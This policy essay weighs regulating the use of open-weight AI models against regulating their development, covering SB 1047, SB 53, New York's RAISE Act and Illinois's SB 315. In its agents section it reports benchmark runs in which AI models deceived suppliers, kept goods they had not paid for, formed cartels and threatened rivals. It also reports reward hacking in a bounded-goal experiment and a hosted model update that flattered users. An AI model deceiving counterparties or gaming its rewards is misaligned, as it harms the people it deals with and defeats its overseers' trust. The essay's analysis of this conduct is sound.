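# Regulating the use of AI instead of its development as an answer to open-weight risk

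## What are open-weight agents, and what would it mean to regulate their use?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download the model, alter it and run it. A government worried about what people might do with such models can regulate their development or their use. Development-based regulation applies to training a model or releasing its weights, while use-based regulation applies to what people do with the model, whoever built it. The two approaches were publicly debated in 2024 over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have imposed safety duties on the developers of very large models. Defenders of open-source AI argued that the law should punish harmful uses instead of restricting the building and publishing of models.

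Regulating use is easiest to accept as an answer to open-weight risk when the user is a company with an address and a reputation to lose. It is harder to judge when one person working from home under false names runs a model that acts on its own for months and does harm that nobody notices until later.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model takes in text and computes what should come next. Its weights, a very long list of numbers, store what it has learned. In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, Howard (2024) prints the first ten weights of Llama 3 70B, a model by Meta, which begin 0.0005, 0.0005, 0.0004, 0.0012. The code that multiplies the weights with the input is fewer than 300 lines long. Training starts with random weights. The computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares the result with the word that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly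 to bring the result closer to that word. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a finished model and takes far less time. Howard's example is Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that answered a question about Taiwan by saying it "has never been a country". A fine-tuned version called Dolphin, which took roughly 0.03% of the original training time, answered that Taiwan is a sovereign state with a complex political status. An American reader and a Chinese official may well disagree about whether that change repaired the model or sabotaged it. In both cases, people who hold copies of a model can undo the developer's choices about how it behaves.

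### What a provider can see and stop

Many people use AI through a hosted model, which runs on servers the provider controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) explains that this control lets a provider check who its customers are, watch for misuse, enforce its terms, and patch or withdraw a faulty model. The paper compares GPT-4o, a hosted OpenAI model, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight one. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, but restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no way to recall downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written.

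None of these controls apply when a model runs on a private machine. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants more American open-weight models but accepts that they have no "kill switch". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the open-weight developer Z.AI, write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that once the weights are out, the developer cannot monitor how people use the model or trace misuse back to its source. A hosted provider can also put a hidden mark in everything its model produces, but a person running a local copy does not have to.

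Tse and colleagues point out that people misuse hosted models too, and that providers have only a limited view of what their customers end up doing. Still, a provider can keep records and close accounts. When someone runs a model on a home computer, no AI company has anything an investigator could request.

The same privacy is a large part of the appeal of open weights. The American telecommunications agency NTIA noted in a 2024 report that open weights let people use a model without sharing data with third parties and spread control of the market beyond a few large developers. Tse and colleagues add that they allow research that needs direct access to the weights, and adaptation to languages that the big firms neglect. The privacy that lets a clinic keep its patient notes in the building also lets a swindler work unobserved.

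Not every open-weight model fits in a house. Tse and colleagues stress that the largest ones need substantial computing power, and someone who rents that power brings a cloud company back into the picture. But home equipment goes further than one might expect. The research group Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier, though it warned that the practical lag might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests. (The strongest open-weight models of any size trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.)

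A year after that estimate, Meta released an open-weight model built for autonomous work on consumer hardware. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, Meta's page on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights, the model has about 30 billion weights. Compressed, it takes up about 17 gigabytes, fits on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and runs without cloud servers or a network connection. It scored 76.0 on SWE-Bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software faults, but 23.5 on a set of banking tasks. A home model of late 2026 can therefore do sustained and useful work, but would fail fairly often at some of the things a money-making agent has to do.

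### From a model to an agent

On its own, a model only turns text into more text. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as a model with two pieces of software around it, a scaffold and a harness. The scaffold gives the model particular tools and services, such as a memory or the use of a computer's screen. The harness turns the model's output into actions and returns the results to the model, which then plans the next step, and this loop repeats. The harness can pause for a person's approval before certain actions, or it can run without stopping.

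The deployer, meaning whoever puts the model to work, determines most of what an agent can do. *When Agents Act Unwatched*, a paper from September 2026, argues that an agent's practical limits depend on the tools it can call and the credentials it holds, and treats neither as a property of the language model alone. An agent with access to a calendar can make somebody miss an appointment, but one with the same weights, a payment account and fifty email addresses can do much more harm.

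The deployer also chooses the agent's goal, which may or may not have a stopping point. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon distinguished maximizing, which means looking for the option with the highest value, from satisficing, which means setting an aspiration level for each thing that matters and accepting an option that reaches them all. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) restates this distinction in symbols. An agent told to make as much money as possible is a maximizing agent, because one more dollar always counts. An agent told to earn $500 this month from used books, spend no more than $200 and then stop is a limited-ambition agent.

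Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* offers some evidence of what maximizing agents do in business. In this test, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for three hosted models, which each started with $500 and were told to make as much money as they could. Their average final balances ranged from $9,235 to $14,428, and all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had gone further. Novak's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* (2026) relays Andon Labs' finding that it formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds.

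No real supplier lost anything in these runs. Every model had the same open-ended goal, so the runs did not test how much of the cheating a modest target would have prevented.

Giving an agent a bounded objective may help less than one would hope. Researchers have proposed such objectives as a safer option for AI systems, arguing that they weaken the incentive for extreme actions. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests one kind, a training reward that pays an agent for relieving a need, so that the agent can never collect more relief than the need it began with. On more than one task, agents learned to earn the reward without doing the work it was meant to measure. The experiment concerned training rewards, not instructions in plain English, but the same worry applies to instructions, since an agent with a $500 target can reach it by cheating someone out of $500. The target does limit how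 much the agent takes and how long it goes on, if the agent keeps to it.

### An invented case

The following case and its numbers are invented. A person with $100,000 in assets downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home as an agent. The agent works through email, marketplace and payment accounts in false names. The person tells it to make as much money as possible, sets no end date, and seldom checks what it is doing. There is a 10% chance that the agent commits fraud, which the person did not ask for. If it does, the fraud costs other people $8,000 a day, and nobody discovers it for 250 days, by which time the losses total $2 million.

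When the person starts the agent, the expected loss to others is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000, which is twice what the person owns. If the fraud happens, the actual loss is twenty times what the person owns. Much of that loss comes from the delay in noticing the fraud. If someone had noticed it on the tenth day, the losses would have been $80,000, and the person could have repaid them in full.

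The 10% is the least certain of these numbers. The vending-machine results suggest that a maximizing agent will sometimes cheat, but they come from stronger models in a simulated market and do not measure how often a small model running at home would cheat when dealing with real banks and customers. The true figure could be higher or far lower.

### Where a rule can attach

Several parties stand between the training of the model and the $2 million, and a legislature could address almost any of them.

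| Party | Part in the chain | Rules that could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and releases the weights | Development-based: safety tests before release, limits on what a firm may release |
| Host of the weights | Stores the files and serves the downloads | Development-based: a duty to remove models that fail a safety assessment |
| Modifier | Fine-tunes the weights, and may publish the new version | Development-based for publishing it, use-based for running it |
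| Deployer | Gives the model its tools, accounts and goal | Use-based: duties of supervision, fraud law, damages |
| Online services | Supply the email, marketplace and payment accounts | Use-based: identity checks, reports of suspicious activity, closing accounts |
| Victim | Loses the money | Use-based: a right to claim damages |

Howard distinguishes releasing a model's weights from deployment, which he defines as creating and running a system that uses them. He would have the law regulate only deployment, because he argues that weights harm nobody until someone uses them in a system. The distinction is clear enough when one firm trains a model and another builds a product on it, but less so when someone modifies the model in between. Tse and colleagues observe that people with few resources need not alter a model themselves, because a more skilled group can do it once and publish the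 result. That group has done something very like development, perhaps under a pseudonym and in another country, and the person in the invented case may be running its version rather than the original. Casper and colleagues make the related point that accountability becomes harder to settle as a model passes through more hands and jurisdictions.

Hosts are easier to find. A writer in Tech Policy Press argued in August 2026 that American law can reach both Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and that the main difficulty is with firms and customers abroad. A rule on hosts would determine which models are easy to get, but it would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

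A law that made a developer pay when a stranger commits fraud with its model would not fit neatly into the table. The stranger's use of the model would trigger the penalty, but the developer could respond only before release, by testing more or by not publishing the model. In practice, such a law belongs with rules on development.

A rule that targets use can apply before or after harm occurs. Fraud law and claims for damages apply afterwards. Traffic law includes both kinds of rule, since a driver needs a licence before setting out and owes compensation after a crash, and neither rule governs how cars are made. Howard's proposal also includes both. He points out that theft and illegal profiling are already crimes when someone commits them with AI, and he wants deployed systems to undergo careful testing, with human oversight and automatic checks on inputs and outputs.

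In the invented case, a legislature could require anyone who runs an agent with a payment account to cap its spending and review its transactions every week. This rule on use would bind the person from the first day, before there was any victim. Howard grants that such regulation cannot control what people do and "can only define legal and illegal behaviors". A company that ignored the weekly review would risk an audit or a complaint from its own staff, but the person at home has no auditor or staff, so nobody can tell whether the reviews take place until someone connects the false names to a real one.

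## What did SB 1047 and the laws after it ask of open-weight developers?

SB 1047 put its duties on the firm that trained a model, perhaps years before someone like the person in the invented case downloaded it. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and California's legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Legislators had amended it heavily before passing it, so some of the best-known complaints are about wording that was later removed. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the final text, which was milder towards open-weight developers than the early drafts, though not on every point.

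### Which models and which harms

The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and that computing power cost more than $100 million at market prices. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the dollar figure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis written for legislators, put the most advanced models as of June 2024 at roughly a tenth of the threshold.

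A model small enough for a home computer would probably have stayed far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model processes. A model with 30 billion weights, the size of the Meta model that fits on a gaming card, would have to process about 560 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The committee's analysis cites a leaked figure of 13 trillion for GPT-4. So the bill would have had little bearing on the invented case unless the person was running a copy of a much larger model, most likely on rented machines.

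The developer's duties all concerned what the bill called critical harm. This meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, certain conduct by a model acting largely on its own, and other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model.

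The clause that bears on agents covered a model's own conduct. It applied to a model that "acts with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and causes mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The conduct also had to be something that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether a model can have one in law. The clause avoided this problem because a court would have asked what crime a human would have committed by doing the same things.

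The June draft was narrower because it required conduct amounting to a "serious or violent felony", a label that Californian law mostly reserves for offences such as murder, robbery and arson. The final wording would have covered ordinary fraud, so the agent in the invented case fits the description quite well, but the $2 million loss is far below the $500 million threshold. If 250 people ran the same model and each caused the same loss, the total would reach the threshold. The bill did not settle whether a court should add those losses together. It expressly counted a "series of cyberattacks", but had no such phrase for other crimes.

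### What the developer had to do

SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol explaining how the developer would test for critical harm. The protocol would have had to cover changes that other people might make to the model later, including fine-tuning it, giving it tools, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software. An open-weight developer therefore could not have tested only the version it planned to release, with its safeguards intact.

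Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a document favourable to the bill, explains "reasonable care" as the care that a reasonable person would have taken in a similar situation, and notes that everyone already owes it under negligence law. In judging a developer's care, a court would have considered how good its protocol was, whether it had followed the protocol, and how both compared with those of "developers of comparably powerful models". That comparison might have disadvantaged open-weight firms, because it grouped developers by the power of their models and not by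 how they released them, and a hosted provider can count monitoring and account closures among its safeguards.

The bill also required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a model's actions, and any critical harm that resulted, could be reliably attributed to the model. In the invented case, investigators would also need to know whose computer the model was running on. A hidden mark in every email the agent sent would have identified only the model that wrote them.

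SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", but this covered only training and the models and copies that the developer controlled, not copies on other people's machines. Operators of large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off a customer's models, but only when the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. That rule would not have applied to someone renting a single server to run an agent.

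Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued for a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. For the cheapest covered model, those maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. The violation had to have caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or to have created an imminent risk to public safety, with no $500 million minimum. As written, the bill could have penalized a developer over a $2 million theft if the attorney general showed that the developer's neglect of its safeguards had caused it. The attorney general could also have sought damages. The developer could not have used a licence to shift liability to the downloader, because the bill voided any contract that did so in exchange for access to a model.

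### Which complaints the amendments met

The California Chamber of Commerce raised the open-source objection to an earlier draft of the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it at length. The Chamber objected that developers would have to build a shutdown capability into their models and might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". It thought liability should fall on the user who intended the harm.

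The legislature fully addressed the shutdown complaint. The draft that the Chamber attacked exempted some licensed copies, but its wording was too tangled to reassure anyone. The committee replaced the exemption with the test of control, and told the open-source community in its analysis that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch".

Another complaint was about an exemption from most of the bill's requirements. To qualify, a developer would have had to show that a model would have no hazardous capabilities before training it, when there was nothing to test. The committee deleted the exemption, which removed this problem but meant that every developer of a covered model would have to meet all the requirements.

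SB 1047 was more lenient toward people who modify models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have become the developer of a new one only by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, anyone below that threshold had no obligations. This would have exempted nearly every hobbyist and university laboratory. The summary also says that the legislature removed the bill's only criminal penalty, which was for intentionally lying on a business statement. The final text reserved one of nine seats on a new supervisory board for a member of the open-source community.

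The complaint about downstream uses still held in one respect, because relieving the modifier left the original developer responsible for modifications that used little computing power. In its own analysis, the committee doubted that any developer could meet such a responsibility. It compared the 13 trillion tokens that reportedly went into GPT-4 with OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, a 65-million-fold difference. Yet the bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had used nearly a third of the original minimum computing power. The committee proposed letting a regulator revise this threshold from 2027, but the original developer would still have been responsible for modifications below it.

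The final text made even this less clear. In AGORA's copy, a fine-tuned version counts as a derivative, for which the original developer is responsible, if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that excludes every fine-tune that cost $10 million or less, the kind the committee was worried about. The June draft had no cost condition there. Whoever added the $10 million test to the definition of a new covered model seems to have copied it into the definition of a derivative, where it has the opposite effect. A court might have ignored the mistake. Even if it had not, the developer would still have had to test, before publishing its model, how the model behaved after modification.

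The ban on release remained in the bill through every round of amendment. A provider that hosted its model and found an unreasonable risk could have restricted the model, watched how customers used it and tried again. An open-weight developer would have had fewer options. If it could not make the weights themselves safe enough, it would have had to withhold them. Many opponents thought any such rule targeted the wrong party, however it was worded.

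### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, criticizing it for regulating both too little and too much. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. This could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

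The veto message's complaint about settings supports use-based regulation. Its complaint about size could well support more regulation of development, because a law that addressed it would also have to cover the makers of small models, including models that run at home. Open-source advocates who welcomed the veto are very unlikely to have wanted that. The message never mentions open-source or open-weight models.

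In the veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and clear, enforceable consequences for bad actors. But he would not accept a scheme without an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. He pointed to risk studies under way in federal and state agencies, and to more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks that he had signed in the previous 30 days. He also rejected the view that California should leave the matter to Washington, especially if Congress did nothing.

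The governor's tests do not fit the invented case very well. An agent trading on a marketplace from someone's study is not in a high-risk setting in the usual sense, since no patient or power station depends on it. The losses occur because it runs for 250 days with nobody checking. A law that targeted sensitive sectors would probably miss it, and harsh consequences for bad actors would affect the person running it only after someone had identified that person.

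### The state laws that followed

Newsom commissioned a group of academics and policy experts to study the question, and their June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 largely follow SB 53. All three require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents.

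| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Who owes the fullest duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with revenue over $500 million a year | As in California | As in California |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties; $500 million of damage for some harms | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident | As in California | As in California |
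| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No (repealed in 2026) | No |
| Duty to make actions attributable | Yes | No | No | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes, for copies the developer controls | No | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest civil penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

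SB 53 dropped nearly everything in SB 1047 that had troubled open-weight developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and describes further cuts to meet opposition. Legislators removed a requirement for audits starting in 2030 and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed a requirement in the July 2025 draft, described by the committee at the time, that developers disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled.

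The remaining duty is mostly to publish. Under the enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must write and publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks, what it does to reduce them, and how it reviews both when deciding whether to "deploy" a model. In the statute, "deploy" means making a model available to others "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which includes releasing its weights. The developer must follow its framework or pay a penalty, so if it promises to test its models after fine-tuning, it has to do so. But the law sets no standard for what a developer must promise, and one that promises much less can still comply.

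None of the three laws gives open-weight developers separate safety duties or exempts them from the common ones, but in practice the duties affect them a little differently. Each law requires a developer's framework to describe how it secures "unreleased" weights, a requirement that no longer matters for an open-weight model once it is released. Developers must report serious incidents they discover, and a company that hosts its model is much better placed to discover them than one that releases the weights. Members of the public may also report incidents, so someone harmed by a downloaded model can alert the authorities without relying on the developer.

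Smaller firms have lighter obligations. A developer that crosses the computing threshold but earns $500 million a year or less must publish a short transparency report, report incidents and be truthful about catastrophic risk. However, the penalty clauses in California and New York apply only to large developers, so neither state can use them to fine a smaller firm that ignores these obligations. A person who fine-tunes a published model has none of these obligations unless they used 10^26 operations themselves.

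New York briefly went further. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025 forbade large developers to deploy a model if this "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to a summary on JD Supra. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the threshold for critical harm as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages. This was close to the ban in SB 1047. But Hochul had negotiated changes with legislators, and she signed them on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one modelled on California's law, without the ban. It also defined large developers by revenue instead of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act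 to Align More Closely with California*.

The amended law takes effect in January 2027. It requires large developers to file a statement identifying themselves and their owners, and it exempts universities' academic research. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for a harm, which may appeal to open-weight firms in particular because strangers can alter their models and put them to use.

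Illinois added outside audits with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and which also takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays the main duties until January 2028. From then on, large developers must have a framework and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's transparency rules. The auditor may have no financial stake in the developer, and the developer must publish the report with redactions. Such an audit would show whether a firm had kept its promises about testing before release, but not what people did with the weights afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that only the attorney general can enforce the act, so victims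 cannot use it to sue.

The three laws do address agents of the kind in the invented case. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, with "no meaningful human oversight", commits what would be theft by false pretense (obtaining property by lying) if a human did it. But the damage has to exceed $1 billion, 500 times the loss in the invented case, and it has to arise from a single incident. Eight months of small frauds on different customers would be hard to describe as one incident, and frauds by many separate agents would be even harder.

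The laws reach developers abroad if people in the three states can use their models, but most open-weight models fall below the threshold of 10^26 training operations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed it, though analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may call for further legislation.

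### The federal position

Congress had not imposed comparable duties on developers by early December 2026. Two federal legislators, one from each party, have circulated a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which DLA Piper (2026) described in July. Under the draft, large developers would hire independent organisations to audit them, much as in Illinois, but the federal government would license and oversee the auditors. Legislators circulate such drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the terms could still change a good deal.

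The White House has meanwhile worked against the state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in December 2025 that an executive order by President Trump suggested several ways to attack laws like the RAISE Act, including through the Federal Trade Commission. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

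## Why do open-source advocates want to regulate use instead?

The idea of regulating the use of AI instead of its development is older than SB 1047. In November 2023, while the European Union was deciding how its AI Act should treat general-purpose models, Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral compared them to the programming language C. In a passage that Willison (2023) reproduces, Mensch argued that people write malware in C, but governments respond by banning the malware and strengthening networks, without restricting the language. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same case in 2024. Investors and technology companies were still making it in 2026, by then largely because American officials were considering limits on Chinese open-weight models.

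The case combines several arguments that depend on different facts, so some of them could be right even if others are wrong.

### Safety depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the most careful version of the first argument. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harmful part is the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, which would also block ordinary marketing. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context by hand.

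Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse should be placed where the output would cause harm. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, for example, work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the message.

In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Andrew Ng, an AI entrepreneur and investor, draws on an earlier essay to criticize an early draft of SB 1047. An electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. If motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, Ng argues, they would close down or make motors too small to be useful. He wants regulators to judge each application separately and accepts that they might ban some, such as certain munitions.

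In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen O'Keefe argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Jeremie Harris went further in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, arguing that some of the more extreme risks come from the model itself. Harris called regulating a general-purpose model one use at a time a "losing game of whac-a-mole", because nobody can list everything people will do with it.

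People who borrow Narayanan and Kapoor's position tend to leave out its limits. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and that developers should train models to refuse to make it. Their essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to accidents.

An agent can have far more information than the model in the phishing example, which sees only a single request. An agent that runs an online shop under a false name, for instance, wrote the listing, took the payment and has nothing to send. If its developer trained the model to refuse fraud, the model has most of what it needs to recognise what is happening. Such training might well help in the invented case, since the owner never asked for fraud and had no obvious reason to remove the safeguard (though the owner may have downloaded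 a version after somebody else had removed it). The argument from context is much stronger when a deliberate criminal gives a model one innocent-looking piece of a scheme at a time.

### Developers cannot answer for strangers

In *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, a letter to the bill's authors, Howard compared a model to a word processor, a calculator and a web browser. The maker of a browser cannot ensure that nobody uses it to do harm. Howard argued that if the law made the maker liable anyway, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make browsers. In a later essay, Howard added that a duty to show that a model is safe before releasing it would amount to a ban on release, because anyone can fine-tune a published model.

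Howard supports this with history. In 1501 Pope Alexander VI required printers to get the church's permission before publishing a book. The United States later protected the press and passed narrower laws against particular abuses, such as libel and false advertising. In the 1990s the American government tried to control encryption with export rules and a chip that would have given it access to private communications, and then gradually relaxed the rules. Howard argues that in each case people wanted to restrict a general-purpose tool that turned out to be highly beneficial, and that targeted laws dealt with the abuses.

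Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, answered Ng in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. Marcus asks why open-source developers should be exempt from safety requirements if they cannot certify that their products won't cause massive harm. He accuses Ng of leaving the public to pay for damage on the scale that the bill covered, as chemical factories once left the public to pay for their pollution.

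Ng and Howard were also criticizing requirements stricter than those in the bill the legislature eventually passed, which required developers to take reasonable care. Developers cannot guarantee what strangers will do with a model, but they can test how it behaves after cheap fine-tuning and use the results to decide what to publish.

Open-source advocates argue mainly from the fact that developers lose control of a model when they publish it, but this fact can also support regulating development. Microsoft's industry letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) accepts that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Ng and Howard see this as a reason not to blame developers for what happens afterwards. But Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source website software Drupal and is "firmly in the open-weights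 camp", argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that if a model made catastrophic harm much easier, its release might be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control.

Buytaert would still block a release, but only with clear evidence that the model made catastrophe much easier than existing tools did and that blocking it would reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. Fraud is not a catastrophe under this test, so the $2 million loss in the invented case would not justify withholding a model.

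In Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, takes a position between Howard's and Marcus's. Lambert would hold developers responsible only for "known harms native to the model" and otherwise regulate the systems people build with it. If a model cheats without being told to, its developer would have rather less protection under Lambert's version than under Howard's.

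### Fraud is already a crime

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Matt Perault (2025) points out that if someone hurts another person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker, and legislators do not write a separate code for making hammers. He adds that they did not regulate the technical protocols that carry web pages and email either. He argues that a new law on model development would not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud, because fraud is already illegal. Perault is head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in rules that keep models cheap to build.

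a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* develops the point with a comparison from billiards. Regulating development is a "bank shot", which reaches its target only after bouncing off something else. If the aim is to stop fraud, the firm argues, prosecuting fraudsters is more likely to work than asking everyone who builds a useful tool to predict how others might misuse it.

The guide proposes a presumption that users, not developers, are liable for "prompted outputs". A victim could overcome it by showing that the developer was clearly at fault, for instance by designing a product to cause harm. The firm presents this as a way to keep open-source release possible, since developers who had to pay for other people's misuse would try to restrict what users could do. The presumption fits someone who asks a model for a fraudulent letter, but it is harder to apply when an owner asks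 a model to make a profit and the model commits fraud to do so.

Perault accepts that enforcement may need more money, technical training for prosecutors and better coordination between agencies. Although a16z opposes regulating development, its guide concedes more bluntly that liability rules become "paper tigers" without the capacity to enforce them. It adds that gaps in enforcement make regulating development more tempting, because officials can check compliance more easily than they can prosecute harmful conduct.

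Dean Ball, later a White House adviser on AI and then an OpenAI executive, argued in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (2024) that people were confusing rules on particular uses of AI with laws on conduct that apply whatever the technology. The EU's AI Act contains rules on particular uses, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions at work or in school, with exceptions for medicine and safety. Ball was writing on the day that OpenAI demonstrated a model guessing a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera. A teacher may lawfully guess a pupil's mood from the pupil's face, so Ball saw no obvious reason to forbid a model from doing the same. Like Perault, Ball prefers laws on conduct, such as fraud laws that apply whether or not the fraudster uses AI.

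Ball was replying to the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who had argued that rules on use often reach much further than rules on a technology. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had agreed with Hammond, predicting that a government that checked everybody's use of AI would end up with "universal surveillance", whereas laboratories could handle rules on the technology by themselves. A commenter beneath Ball's essay, evidently Hammond, accepts that laws on conduct are better than the EU's approach, but argues that a computing threshold is narrower than either because it covers only the leading laboratories.

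Laws on conduct don't interfere with a person running an agent at home until someone notices a crime. A rule that applied earlier, such as the weekly review of transactions, might prevent the crime, but officials could enforce it only by looking into what people do on their own computers. Open-source advocates would probably dislike that more than they disliked SB 1047.

### Computing thresholds and large firms

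In a16z's January 2026 podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, Perault and two colleagues argue that rules on development are hard to define, easy to evade and likely to become obsolete. One speaker complains that AI still has no single definition and that earlier definitions now look silly, which leaves "tremendous loopholes". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that policymakers seemed to have settled "rather arbitrarily" on a threshold of 10^26 training operations.

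Use-based rules can also become outdated, as Ball's example of the emotion ban shows. But a fixed computing threshold has a particular weakness, because developers keep getting more ability out of smaller models that stay below it. An open-source advocate may see this as a reason to give up on regulating models, but someone who favours regulating development could equally see it as a reason to test what models can do instead of counting the operations used to train them.

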